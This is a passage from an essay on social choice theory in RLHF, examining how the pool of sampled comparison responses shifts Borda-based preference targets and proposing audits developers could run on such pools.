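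The pool can be seen as giving annotators different amounts of voting power. When an annotator ranks one response above another, the gap between the two responses' Borda scores increases by the pool share of everything the annotator ranks between them, plus half the combined pool share of the two responses.

In Example 1, only the two annotators who prefer R rank G between R and B. If each of the other three has one vote in the choice between R and B, each of these two has (1 + g)/(1 − g) votes, where g is G's share of the pool.

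| G's share | Votes per annotator who prefers R | Total for R | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 2.44 | 3 |
| 33% | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Democratic voting rules are normally anonymous, meaning the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might sometimes have reason to depart from anonymity, such as to give experienced evaluators more weight. Borda is anonymous in this formal sense, because anyone who ranked G in the middle would get the extra votes. But a developer who announced that two of the five annotators had two votes each would have to give a reason, while one who sampled from a cautious model would get the same effect without having to justify it.

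### Should third options count?

Any such effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a third option should not affect the choice between two. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this a condition for combining preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains. If the two annotators in Example 1 changed their ranking from R, G, B to R, B, G, nobody's preference between R and B would change, but with a uniform pool the Borda winner would change from R to B.

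Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule that turns all possible sets of individual rankings into a collective ranking must violate his independence condition, override a unanimous preference or make one person a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the independence condition must be relaxed, so that preferences about other options can have some influence on how two options are ranked. If so, the dispute is about how much influence those preferences should have, and why.

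Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, blames the independence condition for the impossibility because it forces a rule to treat each pair as a separate "silo" and ignore information from the other pairs. In one example, thirty voters rank six candidates. Ten rank them alphabetically (Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred). Another ten keep that order but move Ann to the bottom. The last ten rank Connie first, Ann fifth and Barb last.

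Pairwise votes in which each winner meets the next candidate can elect Fred with a two-thirds majority in the final vote, even though every voter prefers Connie, Deanna and Elaine to Fred. Adding up each candidate's votes across all pairs gives Connie 120, Barb and Deanna 90 each, Ann and Elaine 60 each, and Fred 30. These totals are Borda scores, and Saari argues that they recover the information lost in the separate votes.

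Saari has also argued that rankings that form a cycle should cancel out, since each option appears once in each position. Example 2 contains five sets of the rankings X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Removing them leaves five of the twenty annotators, who prefer X to Z by four to one, although the full group prefers Z by 11 to 9. Risse objects that the removal is neutral only to someone who already cares about positions in a ranking. Removing each set takes away two votes for Z over X but only one for X over Z, so a defender of majority rule has no reason to accept this as neutral.

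In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) explains more precisely what third options reveal. Arrow's condition has the good purpose of preventing spoilers. Maskin illustrates this with a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries, in which 60% of voters prefer John Kasich to Donald Trump, but Trump gets the most first-place votes because Marco Rubio takes some of Kasich's. Spoilers are not a concern in a case like Example 1, where G takes no first-place votes from other options because nobody ranks it first.

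G's position can also indicate how strongly people feel. Maskin imagines an observer who cannot tell the options apart in advance, so swapping the utilities of any two options gives an equally likely case. This property, called exchangeability, implies that the expected utility gap between two options is larger when a person ranks a third option between them. For instance, if an annotator's three utilities are independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, they average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 from highest to lowest. In Example 1, the expected gap between R and B is then 0.5 for each of the two annotators who prefer R and 0.25 for each of the three who prefer B. The totals are 1 and 0.75, so R has the higher expected utility.

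Maskin therefore proposes a modified condition, under which the order of two options can depend on the other options only through how many of them each person ranks between the two. Borda is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several milder ones, such as treating all voters and all options equally. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite numbers of voters. The milder conditions are necessary because other rules also satisfy the modified condition, and Gendler (2024) studies such rules in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*.

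### When a language model writes the options

In Saari's example, removing Deanna, Elaine and Fred leaves three candidates who form a perfect cycle and tie. Connie's lead comes entirely from the three removed candidates, whom every voter ranks directly below her. In an election, those three chose to stand, but if the candidates are sampled responses, they could be weaker drafts of Connie's answer. Had the model written three weaker drafts of Ann's answer instead, Ann would have the 120 votes and win, even though no one's opinion of the three main answers had changed. The extra comparisons do contain information, but some of it is about the sampler rather than the voters' preferences among the main answers.

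Maskin's argument seems stronger at first, but it applies equally to any model. If a model writes responses independently and the observer knows nothing else about them, the responses are exchangeable, and a response that falls between two others is evidence of a larger gap between them. The cautious model and the one that seldom refuses both produce exchangeable responses, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about the same five people. Risse quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett's remark that Borda becomes a less crude measure of strength of preference as the number of options grows. Sampling thousands of responses makes the count more precise, but the count still measures distance by what that model tends to write.

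A preference can also look weak because the model wrote no response that falls between the two being compared. In the example of the dying father, the three annotators who want advice have no response to place between R and B. If the model also writes H, a hesitant recommendation that leaves the decision open, the three would rank B, H, R, G, and the two might rank R, G, H, B. With equal shares, R and B now tie. The three want advice no more strongly than before, but the data now contain a response that shows how far apart they place R and B.

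Exchangeability fails outright when developers know more about where the responses came from. If they pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's, then even before anyone judges the answers, they expect the weak model's to rank lower.

Maskin's theorem also covers only rules that treat all options equally, whereas a sampled pool gives frequent responses more weight. Maskin accepts that equal treatment does not suit every setting, because a status quo may deserve some privilege. He leaves open exactly which rules satisfy the other conditions when equal treatment is not required. So a good argument for Borda does not justify the Borda score that a given dataset produces. Defenders of Borda are right that the two annotators' willingness to accept a refusal is evidence about how much they dislike B. A developer who wants to act on that evidence could ask all five annotators how much they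 mind each answer, which would be more reliable than inferring it from a refusal rate.

### The case that this is ordinary engineering

A developer might reply that the choice of baseline rarely matters because the targets often coincide. In the test with 64 responses per prompt, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner about three quarters of the time. The KL penalty also limits how far training can move the model. The table shows how many times more likely the model is to write R than B after training to maximise the win rate against a fixed pool, when the reference policy writes both equally often.

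| Penalty strength τ | G is a third of the pool | G is a tenth of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 786 | 0.007 |

The pool hardly matters when the penalty is strong. The developer could add that thousands of training choices affect a model's answers, and that calling them all value judgments would make the term useless.

The last point is correct, which is why the conditions are narrow. A learning rate can also change which response wins, but a developer can choose it by how well training converges. The developer has no comparable technical standard for deciding how many refusals to include in the pool for the dying-father prompt.

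The other two points are weaker. Agreement on most prompts is little evidence about contested ones, and measurements of how often targets coincide do not separate error from disagreement. The number of prompts that meet all three conditions is therefore unknown. If the reference policy writes B nine times as often as R, a strong penalty largely preserves that ratio, so the developer has replaced one baseline with another. Halpern and colleagues warn that a weaker penalty can cause preference collapse, in which training concentrates probability on a few high-reward responses and amplifies majority views.

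### Who should choose the pool

In an election, the list of candidates is fixed, and every voter can see it. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that RLHF evaluators see only samples from an infinite space of prompts and responses. Developers often pick the prompts by hand, and the evaluators may not represent the wider population. The paper divides the task into generalising from known preferences to new outputs and aggregating the preferences of people who disagree, and says that research has focused almost exclusively on generalisation. The pool of sampled prompts and responses affects both, so a developer who chooses it to improve generalisation also changes the aggregation, perhaps without noticing.

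Conitzer and colleagues start from the stakeholders, the people an AI system will affect. When developers cannot ask all of them, they could select a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to others. These proposals concern who gives feedback, but the same group could also choose the comparison pool. It could compare a few candidate pools, using example prompts where the choice of pool changes the winning response, and would not have to judge thousands of responses.

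Another suggestion is to let evaluators write the response they want. In Example 1, two annotators would write R, three would write B and none would write G, so B would win. This removes the sampler's influence, but it also removes the evidence that the two who want R feel more strongly. Someone still has to decide whether that is an improvement.

Some conflicts between annotators do not require choosing one side. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that developers can personalise from judgments that must apply to all users. An assistant could ask the person with the dying father whether they want a recommendation, and both groups of annotators would then get the kind of answer they prefer. Halpern and colleagues caution that personalising to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

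Developers can't personalise a rule that has to cover everyone, such as whether a model should help with a dangerous request. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller's view that Borda often works well but that key normative decisions might call for majority rule. A developer who followed this advice would use different targets for different prompts and would need a defensible way to decide which prompts raise key normative questions.

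### Majority and equilibrium targets take sides too

With majority labels or a maximal lottery, G's share no longer matters in Example 1, and B always wins. Each annotator gets one vote between R and B. Choosing either method therefore means ignoring how strongly annotators feel, either on principle or because the evidence for it is too poor. A proportional target would give each group a share of the answers, which commits the developer to a model that answers the same question in different ways.

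The rules differ more when preferences form a cycle. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three options, Borda ranks C first, a rule that repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes chooses A, and a rule that drops the narrowest majority in the cycle chooses B. Each rule has a rationale, and none can serve as the neutral default.

Risse defends a multiplicity thesis, which holds that several rules can be reasonable in the same situation. A majoritarian rule can choose the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, while Borda orders options by their average position. Each rule maximises a different quantity, and neither side has an argument that should persuade someone who cares about the other quantity. Risse also warns against rejecting a rule for one odd result without weighing the arguments in its favour. In a reply, Saari's *Which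 is better* (2006) objects that Risse's use of "reasonable" lacks substance. Even if that dispute remains unsettled, developers need a reason for choosing either target.

Even if we knew everyone's exact utilities, we would still have to judge whether it matters how evenly they are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is 2 in both cases. Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities instead of adding them, favours the even distribution. For two people, the product is 4 for the even distribution and 3 for the uneven one.

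### Checks a developer could run

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that many machine learning systems already make social choices without explicit normative scrutiny, and suggest auditing them against the axioms of social choice theory. A useful audit of opponent pools would need little beyond the data developers already have.

Technical reports often name the models that wrote the responses in the comparison pool. For contested topics, they could also give the share of each kind of answer that remains after filtering, including refusals. Readers would also need to know how the developer formed the pairs and whether each label records one person's choice or a majority's.

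The developer should name several defensible baseline pools before looking at the results, so that nobody can choose a pool for the winner it produces. The developer can then test each pool on the existing labels by multiplying each pair's training loss by the pair's frequency in the new pool divided by its frequency in the old one, and fitting the reward model again. In Example 1, suppose the new pool reduces G from a third to a sixth and splits the rest equally between R and B. Pairs of R and B then get a weight of 1.56, pairs that include G get 0.63, and the winner changes from R to B. Reweighting cannot supply comparisons that are missing from the data, so the developer may have to collect them.

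The developer should list the prompts whose winner flips when the baseline changes. Near-ties can flip by chance, so the developer should repeat the comparison on separate halves of the data and keep only the prompts that flip the same way in both. New annotators should then judge a sample of these prompts, with enough people per pair to measure the split. Identifying a 60 to 40 majority correctly 95% of the time takes about 65 people. If a fact is in dispute, the developer should show annotators the evidence and check the answer independently.

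On the remaining prompts, the choice of pool favours one group over another. The developer can publish these prompts, state which group each pool favours, and ask the people affected which pool they would choose. If careful testing across a wide range of prompts leaves no such prompts, that would be good evidence that the choice of pool is an ordinary engineering decision for that model.
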